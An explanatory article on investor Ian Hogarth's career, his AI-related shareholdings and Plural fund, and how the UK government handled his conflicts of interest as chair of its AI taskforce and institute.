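# Ian Hogarth's investing career, AI portfolio and conflict-of-interest questions

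## How did Ian Hogarth become an AI investor, and what did he own?

Ian Hogarth is a British entrepreneur who co-founded Songkick, a service that tells people about upcoming concerts. He later invested his own money in more than fifty start-ups that use machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data. In 2021 he co-founded Plural, a firm that invests in young European technology companies. In June 2023 the British government made him chair of a new body that studies the risks of the most advanced AI models.

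That appointment raised a reasonable public question about whether Hogarth, as chair, would judge AI companies fairly while he had money in them. The body examines models from companies such as Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and Hogarth owned shares in Anthropic. He had disclosed the stake two months before the appointment, in a *Financial Times* essay that called for a slower race towards superintelligent AI.

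The body belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a government ministry, and has had four names:

- June 2023: Foundation Model Taskforce (a foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and that suits many tasks, such as the models behind chatbots)
- September 2023: Frontier AI Taskforce
- November 2023: AI Safety Institute
- February 2025: AI Security Institute

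Below, "the taskforce" means the body under its first two names, and "the institute" means the same body since November 2023. The main public record of Hogarth's interests is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's gov.uk page *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), called "the published declaration" here. It dates his first term as chair from 12 June 2023, but further down gives 14 June as the day he was appointed. The "AI Taskforce" mentioned in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) is a separate body.

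### How angel investors and venture capital firms make money

An angel investor puts their own money into young companies, usually in return for a small shareholding. Start-ups rarely pay dividends, so the angel normally earns nothing until someone buys the shares. That can happen when another company takes over the start-up, when the start-up joins a stock exchange, or when a later investor buys the shares privately. Many start-ups fail before then, so the angel relies on a few large successes to cover the losses.

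A small percentage stake in a start-up can be worth a lot of money. Suppose an angel investor pays £25,000 for 0.5% of a start-up, and that stake shrinks to 0.2% when the company issues new shares to later investors. If a buyer eventually pays £500 million for the whole company, the angel investor receives £1 million, forty times what they paid.

A venture capital firm invests money that outside investors, called limited partners, commit to a fund for about ten years. *Plural raises €400M fund* (Palchynska, 2024) reports that Plural's limited partners have included American and British university endowments, foundations, insurers and family offices, which manage the wealth of rich families. The firm's general partners choose the companies. The firm typically takes an annual fee of around 2% of the fund, then about 20% of any profit, known as carried interest. If a €250 million fund on those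 terms returned €750 million, the profit would be €500 million and the firm's share €100 million. Plural's own terms may differ.

When Hogarth became chair, he was both an angel investor and a general partner in a fund, and these roles raise different problems for someone in public office. An angel investor owns shares directly and can sell them. A general partner has a claim on the profits of a whole fund, which is much harder to sell piece by piece, and also helps decide what the fund buys next.

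### Songkick

Hogarth was interested in AI before he became an investor. He studied engineering at Cambridge, and on his website he describes building an early computer vision system in 2004 that classified images of cancer biopsies. His first company, however, was about live music.

The idea came from Michelle You, a writer and magazine editor in New York who kept missing concerts she wanted to see. She had met Hogarth in Beijing, where both were studying Chinese at Tsinghua University. In Y Combinator's *Female Founder Stories* (2015), she recalls asking Hogarth and his university friend Pete Smith to build something to scan her iTunes library and email her when a band in it came to town. Hogarth and Smith took the idea to Y Combinator, an American programme that invests small sums in large batches of start-ups, and won a place in the summer of 2007. She helped at weekends and then joined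 them.

Songkick had three founders. Some reference works name Matt Jones as a founder, but he founded a different company, CrowdSurge, in 2008 and joined Songkick when the two firms merged in June 2015. The merger probably also explains why a 2018 joint press release from Live Nation and Songkick's parent company dates Songkick's founding to 2008.

CrowdSurge ran ticket sales for artists. Musicians often receive some of the tickets for their own shows to sell to fans before the general sale, and the merged company handled these "presales". Hogarth and Jones shared the post of chief executive until January 2016, when Jones took it alone. On 22 December 2015, according to Law360's *Complete Entertainment Resources LLC v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc. et al* (2015), the company had sued the concert promoter Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster in California for breaking competition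 law. The complaint, as summarised in Fox Business' *Songkick Files Antitrust Suit Against Live Nation, Ticketmaster*, accused Live Nation of trying to force service fees onto presale tickets, which made them cost as much as Ticketmaster's own tickets or more. It also accused Live Nation's chief executive, Michael Rapino, of threatening to withhold Live Nation's services from artists who insisted on using Songkick.

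Live Nation described the case in its 2017 annual report. The company won a partial dismissal in spring 2016 and countersued, alleging that Songkick had interfered with Ticketmaster's contracts with venues. In February 2017 Songkick added a trade-secrets claim concerning a former employee who had gone to work for Ticketmaster. That October the court restricted the evidence of Songkick's damages expert but refused to decide the case in Live Nation's favour without a trial. The two sides settled in January 2018, the month the trial was due to start.

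Accounts of the settlement differ by $20 million. Hogarth writes that Ticketmaster paid Songkick's shareholders $130 million. Live Nation's *Form 8-K* (2018), a notice to the American financial regulator, gives a lump sum of $110 million, excluding the price of certain assets it bought from Songkick at the same time. Those assets were the ticketing platform, software that blocked ticket touts, other applications and a set of patents. A price of about $20 million for them would reconcile the two figures, but Live Nation's two filings do not state that price or how much of the money reached Hogarth personally. The settlement came too late to fund his first AI investments, which he dates to 2014.

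Songkick's parent sold the concert discovery service and the brand to Warner Music Group in July 2017 and closed the ticketing arm in October, while the lawsuit was still going on. In November 2025 Warner sold Songkick to Suno, a company whose AI generates music. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno* covers the wider deal, which also ended Warner's copyright suit against Suno. IQ Magazine's *AI music company Suno acquires Songkick from WMG* quotes Suno's promise to keep the service running. Hogarth helped to create the brand, but Warner was the seller, so the deal gives no information about his own AI holdings.

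### The angel portfolio

Hogarth began investing in AI companies while he was still running Songkick. On his website, he says he has invested in over 50 start-ups since 2014 that apply machine learning in fields from drug discovery to sales and defence. He names six of his investments there: Anthropic, Cleo, Chorus AI, Hopin, Helsing and Kheiron Medical. Hopin ran online events and was not mainly an AI business. The published declaration adds Conjecture, Lakera, Stability AI and Faculty. The two pages list ten companies in total, so most of the portfolio he describes is unnamed.

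Neither page gives purchase dates, so the ranges below are based on the year each company began and the date by which Hogarth is known to have held its shares. DSIT labels a company "in scope" if its business relates directly to the work of the taskforce or institute.

| Company | What it does | When he invested | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Develops the Claude family of AI models | Between 2021 and April 2023 | In scope; he has sold |
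| Conjecture | Researches ways to keep advanced AI under human control | Between 2022 and June 2023 | In scope; he has sold |
| Lakera | Protects AI applications against attack and misuse | Between 2021 and June 2023 | In scope; he has sold |
| Stability AI | Develops image generators, including Stable Diffusion | By June 2023 | In scope; he has arranged to make no personal gain from the shares |
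| Faculty | Builds AI systems for businesses and public bodies | By June 2023 | Not in scope; he sold anyway |
| Helsing | Makes AI software and drones for armed forces | At or near its start in 2021 | On his website's list; the declaration does not name it |
| Chorus AI | Records and analyses sales calls | 2014 or later | The American data company ZoomInfo bought it in 2021 |
| Cleo | Runs a money-management app in the form of a chatbot | 2014 or later | On his website's list; the declaration does not name it |
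| Kheiron Medical | Makes software that reads breast-screening images | 2014 or later | The American imaging company RadNet bought it in 2024 |

The size of his stakes is not public. He called his Anthropic stake small but gave no percentage, and neither his website nor the declaration lists the value of any holding. It is therefore impossible to say how much of his wealth depended on AI companies in June 2023, or which of them mattered most to him financially.

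In June 2026 the website still listed Anthropic among Hogarth's investments, although DSIT had by then recorded the sale. The list most likely mixes past and present investments, since it also includes Chorus AI, which had belonged to ZoomInfo for five years. The published declaration is better evidence of what Hogarth still owns, but it does not name the companies that DSIT judged to be out of scope, which appear only as "a number of financial interests".

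Helsing deserves closer attention than the other companies outside DSIT's list because Hogarth was involved from the start. Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded the company in Germany in 2021. Its software interprets data from military sensors and helps to operate aircraft and other weapons, and it also builds attack drones. Daniel Ek, the co-founder of Spotify, is one of its main backers. Khaled Helioui, one of Hogarth's partners at Plural, invested in Helsing's seed round, the first substantial sale of shares to outsiders. Helioui writes in *Why we invested in Helsing* that he was following Hogarth, "who was involved since inception". That suggests a closer relationship than a small investment among fifty others, though Hogarth lists Helsing only as an investment. Plural has since invested too. Tech.eu's *Plural* (2026), a database profile of the firm, lists it as a participant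 in a €450 million round in July 2024, and puts the two Helsing rounds that Plural joined at about €2.0 billion in total. Those sums cover all the investors, and Plural's share may be small. Hogarth has still had two financial links to one of Europe's largest defence start-ups, through his own investment and through his firm's.

Hogarth also became known as a commentator on AI. From 2018 he co-wrote the *State of AI Report*, a free annual survey of AI research, business and politics, with Nathan Benaich, another AI investor. Editions of the report have carried a general disclosure that its authors invest in or advise some of the companies whose work they cite.

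### Plural

By the time he became chair, Hogarth had moved from angel investing to venture capital. He founded Plural with Helioui, an early backer of Uber and Deliveroo, and two Estonian entrepreneurs: Taavet Hinrikus, a co-founder of the money-transfer company Wise, and Sten Tamkivi, a former Skype executive. Plural's first fund, described in Estonian World's *Estonian entrepreneurs co-found a €250 million European investment fund*, opened in June 2022. The founders argued that people who have built companies make better investors in difficult start-ups than career financiers do. In *mRNA pioneer and founder turned investor Carina Namih joins Plural*, Hogarth calls this experience "scar tissue". Namih, who had co-founded a biotechnology company, became the fifth partner in March 2023. Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty, a former Uber executive, has since become the sixth.

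Plural's second fund, of €400 million, followed in January 2024, 18 months after the first and after 26 investments, according to EU-Startups' *London based Plural doubles down on founder investment model* (2024). In November 2026 Plural announced a further €1 billion, bringing the total to about €1.65 billion. Technopolis News' *Plural raises $1.1B for Europe's next moonshots* (2026) reports that two thirds of the new money will go to a third early-stage fund and the rest will buy more shares in selected companies as they expand. KPMG (2026), which counts Plural as a Baltic investor because of its Estonian side, found that it had invested €484 million outside the Baltic states by the end of 2025, a good part of the earlier money.

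Plural invests in AI, but is less focused on it than Hogarth's personal portfolio was. Tech.eu counts 48 funding rounds in 34 companies up to November 2026, of which eight were in energy, seven in AI, and five each in health technology and robotics. Those numbers are almost certainly too low, because the database lists only eight rounds for 2022 and 2023 combined, while Plural itself claimed 26 investments in that period. The categories also understate Plural's investment in AI, since Helsing sells AI for defence and several other companies supply equipment that AI systems run on.

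Hogarth's own deals have followed the same broad pattern. He led Plural's investments in Proxima Fusion and Unitary, according to *Ian Hogarth*, a speaker profile from the Slush technology conference. Proxima Fusion is a German company that wants to build fusion power plants using stellarators, which hold extremely hot gas in place with twisted magnetic fields. It raised €130 million in June 2025 and €409 million in July 2026. Unitary uses AI to find harmful material on online platforms. Hogarth also chairs Phasecraft, which writes software for quantum computers. He got to know Namih on Phasecraft's board, and she had invested in the company before she joined Plural.

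In February 2025 the published declaration listed six directorships:

- Plural UK Management Limited
- Hadash Limited
- Unitary Limited
- Proxima Fusion GmbH
- Phasecraft Limited, as chair
- Oriole Networks Limited, which uses light to connect computers in data centres

Tech.eu lists Unitary, Proxima Fusion, Phasecraft and Oriole Networks among the companies Plural has backed. Hogarth's board work therefore overlaps almost completely with his work for the firm. The declaration also records that he would continue his duties at Plural while chair.

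Plural's legal structure has changed since Hogarth's appointment. He and Hinrikus had each controlled 20% of Plural UK Management, the firm's British management company. City AM's *AI Security Institute chair moves investment firm away from UK* reported, citing company filings, that an Estonian company, AS Plural Estonia, took full ownership in February, apparently of 2025. City AM described the change as a headquarters move from London to Estonia, at a time when British founders feared a new tax on people who leave the country. Plural said it wanted to "maximise operational efficiencies and flexibility" and that its British operations would continue. The British company's ownership record now leads to the Estonian parent rather than directly to Hogarth. City AM did not report what share of the parent he holds.

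## Did his investments conflict with his calls to slow AI down?

Hogarth published "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the *Financial Times* in April 2023, while he was still a private investor. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent system that could keep improving itself without human help, and warned that it might make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Longreads quotes his distinction between "two paths to disaster", one that already harms particular groups of people and another that could quickly affect all life on Earth.

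Hogarth wanted AI companies to spend more on alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He urged governments to question the companies' leaders under oath about how soon they expected to build superintelligent systems and what security problems they had found in testing. He also suggested that the leading laboratories coordinate more closely or even merge. He expected the race to continue anyway, probably until a catastrophe alarmed the public.

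Near the end, he called himself "a small shareholder in Anthropic". He credited the company with having 42% of its team working on alignment in 2021, but judged that it was "locked in the same race" as DeepMind and OpenAI. For that reason he supported significant regulation and a plan to turn these companies into something like Cern, the physics laboratory that European governments fund jointly. He said he would still back start-ups that worked on alignment and safety or developed "narrowly useful AI", but could "no longer invest in those that further contribute to this dangerous race".

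A critic could accuse Hogarth of inconsistency, self-interest, or helping to make AI policy too narrow. Each charge needs different evidence, and some are stronger than others.

### Inconsistency

The charge is that Hogarth condemned a race while standing to profit from it. He did keep a financial interest in a company he counted among the racers, Anthropic. His pledge covered only new investments, and he still held his Anthropic shares when the government appointed him two months later. He agreed to sell them as a condition of the job. If Anthropic had done well in the meantime, he would have gained.

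His alarm about AI also came from his work as an investor. According to *TIME*'s *Ian Hogarth* (2023), he made his fortune by investing in machine-learning companies. He told the magazine that time spent with their founders had shown him where the technology was heading, and that this had made him "quite uncomfortable".

The obvious reply is that Hogarth disclosed the stake himself, in the same essay, so readers could discount his views if they wished. A second reply is that his pledge dealt with the part of his investing that could affect the race. When a start-up issues new shares, the buyer's money goes to the company, which can spend it on computers and researchers. When an existing shareholder sells to another investor, the company usually receives nothing. By refusing to buy new shares, Hogarth could deny the laboratories a little money, whereas selling his Anthropic shares would only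 have changed who owned them.

It did not reduce his own potential profit, though. He could have promised to sell when he found a buyer, or to give away any gain. The charge is therefore fair for the weeks between the essay and his appointment, but mild, because he was open about the holding and did not exempt Anthropic from his criticism.

### The investment pledge since 2023

Most of Hogarth's publicly known later investments fit the pledge. Proxima Fusion and Phasecraft, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists among his directorships, are not trying to build superintelligent AI, and Unitary uses AI only for a narrow task.

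Oriole Networks, where he was also a director, is a harder case. Developers train a large AI model by spreading the work over thousands of chips, which constantly exchange data, and slow connections leave expensive chips idle. Oriole's optical links are meant to speed up these exchanges. The company does not build AI models, and faster links have many other uses, but its products could help the laboratories that Hogarth wanted to slow down. Whether this breaks the pledge depends on how broadly one reads "contribute", which could cover most suppliers of AI hardware or only the laboratories themselves.

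Hogarth and Plural have both invested in Helsing, a defence company. Its systems do particular military jobs, so they probably count as narrow AI. The pledge contained no promise about weapons, though many people who worry about AI would still object to these systems.

Outsiders cannot fully check the pledge because the public record of his holdings is incomplete and undated. He made the pledge only for himself, so it does not bind his partners at Plural, though he shares in the profits from the investments they choose. None of the companies he is publicly known to have invested in since April 2023 builds general-purpose AI models.

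### Self-interest

A more serious accusation is that the rules Hogarth wanted could have made him richer. Regulation often costs companies the same amount whatever their size. Suppose that every developer of an advanced model had to pay $3 million for safety tests. OpenAI, which raised $300 million in April 2023 according to *TIME*, would have spent 1% of that money on the tests, while a competitor that had raised $3 million would have spent all of it. Such rules can protect established laboratories like Anthropic from newcomers, which benefits the laboratories' shareholders.

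Safety firms might gain more directly. If the law required businesses to test and protect their AI systems, those businesses would need suppliers. By June 2023 Hogarth held shares in the safety firms Conjecture and Lakera, which gave him a financial interest in his warnings about AI, however sincere they were. The UK government evidently saw the problem, because when it announced his appointment, it said that he would sell personal holdings in companies building "foundation models or foundation model safety tools". His own pledge did not prevent this conflict, because it expressly allowed him to keep investing in safety start-ups.

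The broader term for this worry is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they govern instead of the public. In a February 2024 report on large language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee explained that capture can happen through lobbying, but also because officials lack technical knowledge and come to rely on a small group of experts from industry. Groupthink can have a similar effect. The resulting rules may keep new competitors out of the market.

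Several witnesses had raised this concern. Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, warned against letting large AI businesses form a "government-protected cartel" because of speculative claims about risk. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that dominant companies would use improbable future dangers to distract policymakers. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, warning of regulatory capture at a hearing where Hogarth also gave evidence. Lawrence was concerned that big technology companies wanted to keep their systems closed to avoid disruption. Some of these critics had interests too. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, invests in AI start-ups that strict rules might hurt.

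SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) quotes the committee's conclusion that the risk was "real and growing". The committee recommended that the department measure how new policies affect competition, invite outside criticism, train its officials better and publish proposed technical standards for consultation. The government's response did not satisfy the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell. Computer Weekly reported that she wrote to the responsible minister to complain about a lack of action against capture in key public bodies.

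This shows that people in Hogarth's position can have a motive to favour certain rules. A critic who claims he acted on that motive would need to show that his proposals favoured his holdings, and the evidence for that is mixed. The Cern plan would have hurt Anthropic's shareholders, since a publicly run laboratory would have had no commercial gains to share with them. His suggestion that the leading laboratories merge fits the accusation better, because a merger would have reduced competition between a handful of companies and might have rewarded their owners.

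Hogarth had also invested in AI companies whose interests conflicted. Anthropic keeps its models closed, while Stability AI has released many of its models for others to download and adapt. Stability AI's head of public policy, Ben Brooks, sat alongside Hogarth at the Lords hearing and argued that open models make AI safer and more accessible. The committee's report cites Hogarth for the opposing point that developers have fewer ways to recall and repair an open model if it proves harmful. That point weakened the case for Stability AI's products, although a suspicious reader could say that it helped Anthropic.

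Hogarth's post gave him limited power to favour anyone through regulation. The taskforce studied AI models and could not license or fine the companies that made them. Government policy at the time, set out in March 2023, was for existing regulators to apply five general principles without new legal force. Hogarth had a financial interest in some forms of regulation, but there is no public evidence that it determined what he recommended, and the Lords committee reported no suggestion that it did.

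### What the state gained from an investor

Hogarth's defenders can also argue that the government needed the knowledge he had gained from investing. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that when he arrived, the department had only one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had left a doctorate to advise the Secretary of State. After 11 weeks, he said, the taskforce had recruited a team with 50 years of combined experience in advanced AI. He argued that the team was needed because AI companies had until then been "marking their own homework". He thought OpenAI and DeepMind had made earnest efforts to assess the safety of their own systems, but that the state could not keep relying on those efforts.

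This is a good reason to appoint someone with his background, but not to let them keep their shares, because they would still have the knowledge after selling. It also does not fully answer the worry about capture. An official who understands the industry is harder for companies to mislead, but may share more of their assumptions. The Lords committee cited Hogarth's evidence on the shortage of public expertise, and wanted both closer links with industry and stronger safeguards.

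### Criticism in the press

Much of the hostile coverage in 2023 was about the taskforce as a group. The Citizens, a non-profit organisation that investigates technology and democracy, published a report shortly before the government's AI Safety Summit that November. The Citizens alleged that the taskforce was "riddled with conflicts of interest to Big Tech and government". Its detailed findings concern four other people:

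- Paul Christiano, an adviser, had led a research team at OpenAI until 2021, and The Citizens could not establish whether he still had a financial interest in the company.
- Matt Clifford, the advisory board's vice-chair, had co-founded an investment company that counted two founders of DeepMind among its backers.
- Yoshua Bengio, another adviser, had founded a research institute in Montreal that received about $10 million from Google between 2016 and 2022.
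- David Krueger, a researcher on the taskforce, had received about $2.3 million from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has paid for much research on catastrophic AI risk.

The report mentions Hogarth only when it quotes the government on his duty to identify and address conflicts. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, which is based on the same investigation, repeats the quotation and then asks, "What about the rest of the group?" It treats the arrangements for Hogarth as a standard the others should also have met. Neither publication mentions his shares in Anthropic or any other company.

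Politico and the *Telegraph* had also written about Rishi Sunak's AI advisers that September. Politico's headline was about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers". The Lords committee later cited both articles as signs of public interest in Hogarth and his views on AI policy. There is much less published criticism of his particular holdings. One of the few examples came from the committee, which noted his investments in the field he was to lead and pointed to Conjecture.

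In September 2026 Matt Clifford resigned as chair of Aria, a publicly funded research agency, because he did not want his new job at Anthropic to become a distraction. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that an MP had raised a conflict-of-interest concern. The case shows that ties between Anthropic and British public bodies remain sensitive, but it has no bearing on Hogarth's own conduct.

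### Narrowness

The Citizens also accused large technology companies and effective altruists of together steering the government's focus towards a far-off apocalypse and away from biased algorithms, monopolies and election disinformation. This would count against Hogarth only if policy did shift, people with his interests helped to shift it, and present harms received less attention as a result.

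In the spring of 2023 the government wanted the taskforce to build up British AI capabilities and encourage people to adopt safe models, as well as deal with risks. By November the new institute was concentrating on safety, and the ministry had kept the other tasks. The government had meanwhile disbanded its AI Council, which had promoted the use of AI in business and society. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the Lords that ministers had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought the work had stayed balanced though the rhetoric had changed.

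Hogarth's part in this is less clear. Sunak announced the safety summit on 7 June 2023, days before Hogarth took up his post. The *Financial Times* essay may have influenced the government's thinking, but his appointment did not start the change. The critics also disagreed about what the government was neglecting. The Citizens wanted action on existing harms, while the Lords committee, according to SCL's summary, wanted the government to do more to exploit AI's opportunities and tackle near-term security and social risks.

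Hogarth told *TIME* that the taskforce would give priority to near-term risks, such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to design dangerous pathogens. These are mainly security risks and leave out much of what the critics had in mind. At the Lords hearing, Baroness Harding pointed out that his advisory board included no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth asked for patience and said more members would follow.

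When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it also narrowed the official remit, stating that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Hogarth responded that security had been its focus from the start (Fortune, 2025). His response is broadly consistent with what he had said in 2023, and it is the critics' best evidence that the institute was leaving some present harms to others.

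The narrow focus is harder to connect with his investments. Shareholders in AI companies can gain when officials neglect present harms, because some remedies, such as paying writers whose work trains the models, would immediately cost developers money. But security tests also put pressure on developers, including over models already on sale. Hogarth's Anthropic stake cannot explain his position in 2025, because his agreement with the department had fixed the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023.

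## What did he agree to sell, and what could he keep?

Hogarth agreed to give up his personal shares in companies whose business related directly to the taskforce's work. He could keep his other investments, his directorships and his partnership at Plural, as long as he stayed out of certain decisions. He and Sarah Munby, then the Permanent Secretary (the most senior civil servant) at DSIT, signed a statement of these terms. The government has not published the statement, called "the 2023 agreement" below, but official summaries give its main terms.

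### How DSIT sorted his holdings

The UK government first summarised what Hogarth had agreed to on 18 June 2023, in the notes to its press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. He had agreed to a series of steps to reduce conflicts of interest, and the only example given was the sale of his holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools. Tech Monitor reported that he would sell before he took over as chair. In the notes, the government said that the steps would apply from the start of his role, but it set no deadline for the sales.

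Munby (2023) told the House of Lords in a letter that October that she and Hogarth had gone through his holdings in detail, both direct ones, such as his Anthropic shares, and indirect ones, such as any interest he had through a Plural fund. She wrote that they were "putting in place appropriate mitigations for each one", depending on the business and the type of holding. Her wording suggests that some of the work was unfinished four months after his appointment.

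The published declaration describes a narrower exercise than Munby did. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, holdings outside the taskforce's scope needed no mitigation. Munby may have meant only the holdings that posed a possible conflict.

DSIT judged four companies to be directly in scope. Anthropic and Stability AI are model developers, and Conjecture and Lakera are safety firms, so all four fit the categories in the press release. By February 2025 Hogarth had sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He had also sold his shares in Faculty, although DSIT considered it out of scope. The declaration gives no reason for that sale, but Faculty works for public bodies and could have bid for the taskforce's contracts.

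He kept his shares in Stability AI but "made arrangements" to receive no personal financial gain from them. He might, for example, have promised any proceeds to charity or signed them over to someone else. He may have kept the shares because shareholders in a private company often need its consent to sell, as well as a willing buyer.

The word "gain" is also ambiguous, because it could mean everything he might receive for the shares or only the profit above what he paid. If he could still recover his original investment, he would have had a small financial interest in the company's survival.

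### The price rule

Private shares can take months to sell, and in that time Hogarth could have made money from his own work as chair, for instance if a favourable test result from the taskforce made Anthropic more valuable. The 2023 agreement therefore tied the sale price to the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he would gain nothing from any later rise.

Suppose that Hogarth owned 10,000 Anthropic shares worth £10 each in June 2023, a holding of £100,000. The gain he gave up through the price rule would be:

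gain forgone = number of shares × (share price at sale − share price in June 2023)

| Share price at sale | Market value of the holding | What Hogarth receives | Gain forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30 | £300,000 | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| £10 | £100,000 | £100,000 | None |
| £6 | £60,000 | £100,000 | None; he avoids a £40,000 loss |

The last row shows that the rule could also have protected him. If the shares had fallen after June 2023, he would still have been entitled to the earlier, higher price, provided the buyer had agreed to pay it. A chair who stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly would have had a reason to protect the company, so a conflict-of-interest rule should ideally keep its share price from affecting him at all.

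Hogarth kept whatever he had gained before June 2023. If he had paid £20,000 for the imagined holding in 2021, he would have kept a profit of £80,000. He could not have earned that money through a public post he did not yet hold, so there was no reason for the rule to take it away.

### What Anthropic shares were worth later

Anthropic's value has since risen from the roughly $4 billion given in press reports in spring 2023. In January 2026 the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $350 billion, according to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). It went public that November at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). The shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic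 pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

The company was therefore worth about 375 times as much at its listing price as in spring 2023, but each share had not risen 375-fold. A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and Anthropic repeatedly issued new shares to raise money. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $40 each, for a valuation of $4 billion. If it sells 25 million new shares at the same price, it receives $1 billion in cash and its valuation rises by a quarter to $5 billion, but existing shareholders are no richer because each share is still worth $40.

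Anthropic's listing added 1.127 billion shares, sold at $83 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That is about 6% of the roughly 18 billion shares implied by a $1.5 trillion valuation. Earlier funding rounds and shares given to staff would have widened the gap further.

If the number of Anthropic shares had tripled between 2023 and the listing, each share would have risen about 125-fold in value. The hypothetical £100,000 holding would then have been worth £12.5 million at the listing price, ignoring changes in exchange rates, and Hogarth would have given up a gain of £12.4 million by not keeping it. The tripling is only an assumption, and the true figure could be very different.

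The 2023 agreement probably cost Hogarth a great deal of money, though nobody could have known how much when he signed it. Most of that loss would have come from selling the shares rather than from the price rule, which covered only the period between June 2023 and the sale. He had sold by February 2025, before most of the rise.

### His duties as chair

Hogarth also agreed not to take part in procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information from his work as chair with his outside interests.

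Under the procurement duty, Hogarth would have to leave the decision to others if the institute wanted to buy software from Unitary. As summarised, the duty does not cover choices about which risks to study or what to publish, although these can also affect a company's sales. This gap matters more for the out-of-scope companies, whose shares he could keep, than for the companies whose shares he sold. The declaration lists no procurements.

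The information duty matters because the AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release. Its chair might learn that a forthcoming model can do the same job as a start-up's main product, which would be valuable to anyone deciding whether to invest in that start-up. The published wording bars Hogarth from passing such information to Plural but does not expressly bar him from using it in his own decisions there, though the full agreement may.

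The government set wider terms for Matt Clifford in 2026, before he left Aria for Anthropic. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told a parliamentary committee that Clifford should stay out of decisions affecting the wider AI sector if they might disproportionately benefit Anthropic. Information from his public post was not to be "used to advantage Anthropic", and Aria had to report to the ministry every fortnight on how it was applying the terms. Joining an AI company posed a more direct conflict than owning shares that Hogarth had agreed to sell, but Clifford's terms show that the government could have written broader duties than those in the summary of Hogarth's terms.

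Munby added that the standard business appointment rules would apply to Hogarth when his term ended. These rules limit the jobs people may take after leaving government.

### Plural and the companies he kept

At Plural, Hogarth agreed to stay out of decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also appears to have agreed to have no direct economic interest in such companies, though the declaration's wording is hard to follow. The declaration makes an exception where he is "a minority passive investor in a collective investment vehicle".

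A collective investment vehicle pools money from several investors, as a venture capital fund does. A minority investor owns less than half of the vehicle, and a passive investor does not choose what it buys. The exception would clearly cover a small investment in a fund that other people ran. Without it, Hogarth might have had to sell his holding in a pension fund that owned shares in an AI company.

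It is less clear how the exception applies to Plural's own funds. As a general partner, Hogarth helps choose its investments, so he is not a passive investor in the firm as a whole. DSIT might still treat him as passive towards a particular company if he stayed out of the decision to invest in it.

A lot of money could depend on how the exception is read. Suppose a Plural fund made a profit of €100 million on an in-scope company and the firm kept 20% of it. If Hogarth were entitled to a fifth of the firm's share, he would receive €4 million. He would have to give that up under a strict reading of the exception but could keep it under a looser one. Plural has not published how its partners divide profits.

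The rules probably never applied to Helsing, the defence company in which both Hogarth and Plural invested, because DSIT did not name it as in scope. If DSIT had put it in scope, Hogarth would have had to sell any shares he owned personally and leave Plural's decisions about the company to his partners. His claim to part of the fund's profit would have depended on whether DSIT then considered him passive.

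Unitary would be a harder case because Hogarth led Plural's investment in the company and sits on its board, so he could hardly claim to be passive. The Plural recusal covers only buying and selling. If DSIT put Unitary in scope, the published terms would keep him out of any decision to invest more in it, but would not expressly require him to leave the board.

His other listed directorships raise fewer difficulties. Proxima Fusion works on fusion power and Phasecraft on quantum computing, neither of which the institute studies, and Oriole Networks makes neither AI models nor safety tools. DSIT compared each company only with the institute's work, not with everything the ministry did. This matters most for Phasecraft, because DSIT was also responsible for quantum technology policy, though Hogarth had no known role in it.

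The declaration also covers close family. Hogarth's spouse runs Supercritical, a carbon removal start-up, and has invested in other companies, which DSIT judged out of scope.

### What the declaration leaves out

The published declaration names the in-scope companies and explains in general terms what Hogarth did about them. Some registers disclose less. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025), for example, leaves out personal shareholdings altogether, although members have to disclose them privately. Several details that outsiders would need in order to check Hogarth's arrangements are still missing:

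- the size and value of each stake
- the date of each sale
- the names of the buyers
- the method used to value the shares
- the terms of the Stability AI arrangement
- the names of the out-of-scope companies in which he kept shares

The buyers matter because of the price rule. If shares had risen to £300,000 and Hogarth sold them for £100,000, the buyer would have received a £200,000 discount. That would raise concerns if the buyer was a relative or business partner, but not if it was a stranger or a charity. There is no evidence that he sold to anyone close to him.

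The valuation method matters because private companies have no daily share price. A valuer can start from the price in the latest funding round, but that price may be months old. New investors also often get special rights, such as being repaid first if the company fails, which make their shares worth more than ordinary ones. Two competent valuers could therefore have valued the same holding differently in June 2023.

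The declaration does not show whether Hogarth still holds Helsing shares. If he does, they are among the unnamed interests that DSIT judged to be out of scope. That judgement is defensible, since the institute's published research areas do not include military AI. But Hogarth's post brought him into contact with national security officials. He told the UK Parliament in 2023 that his advisory board included the deputy national security adviser and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

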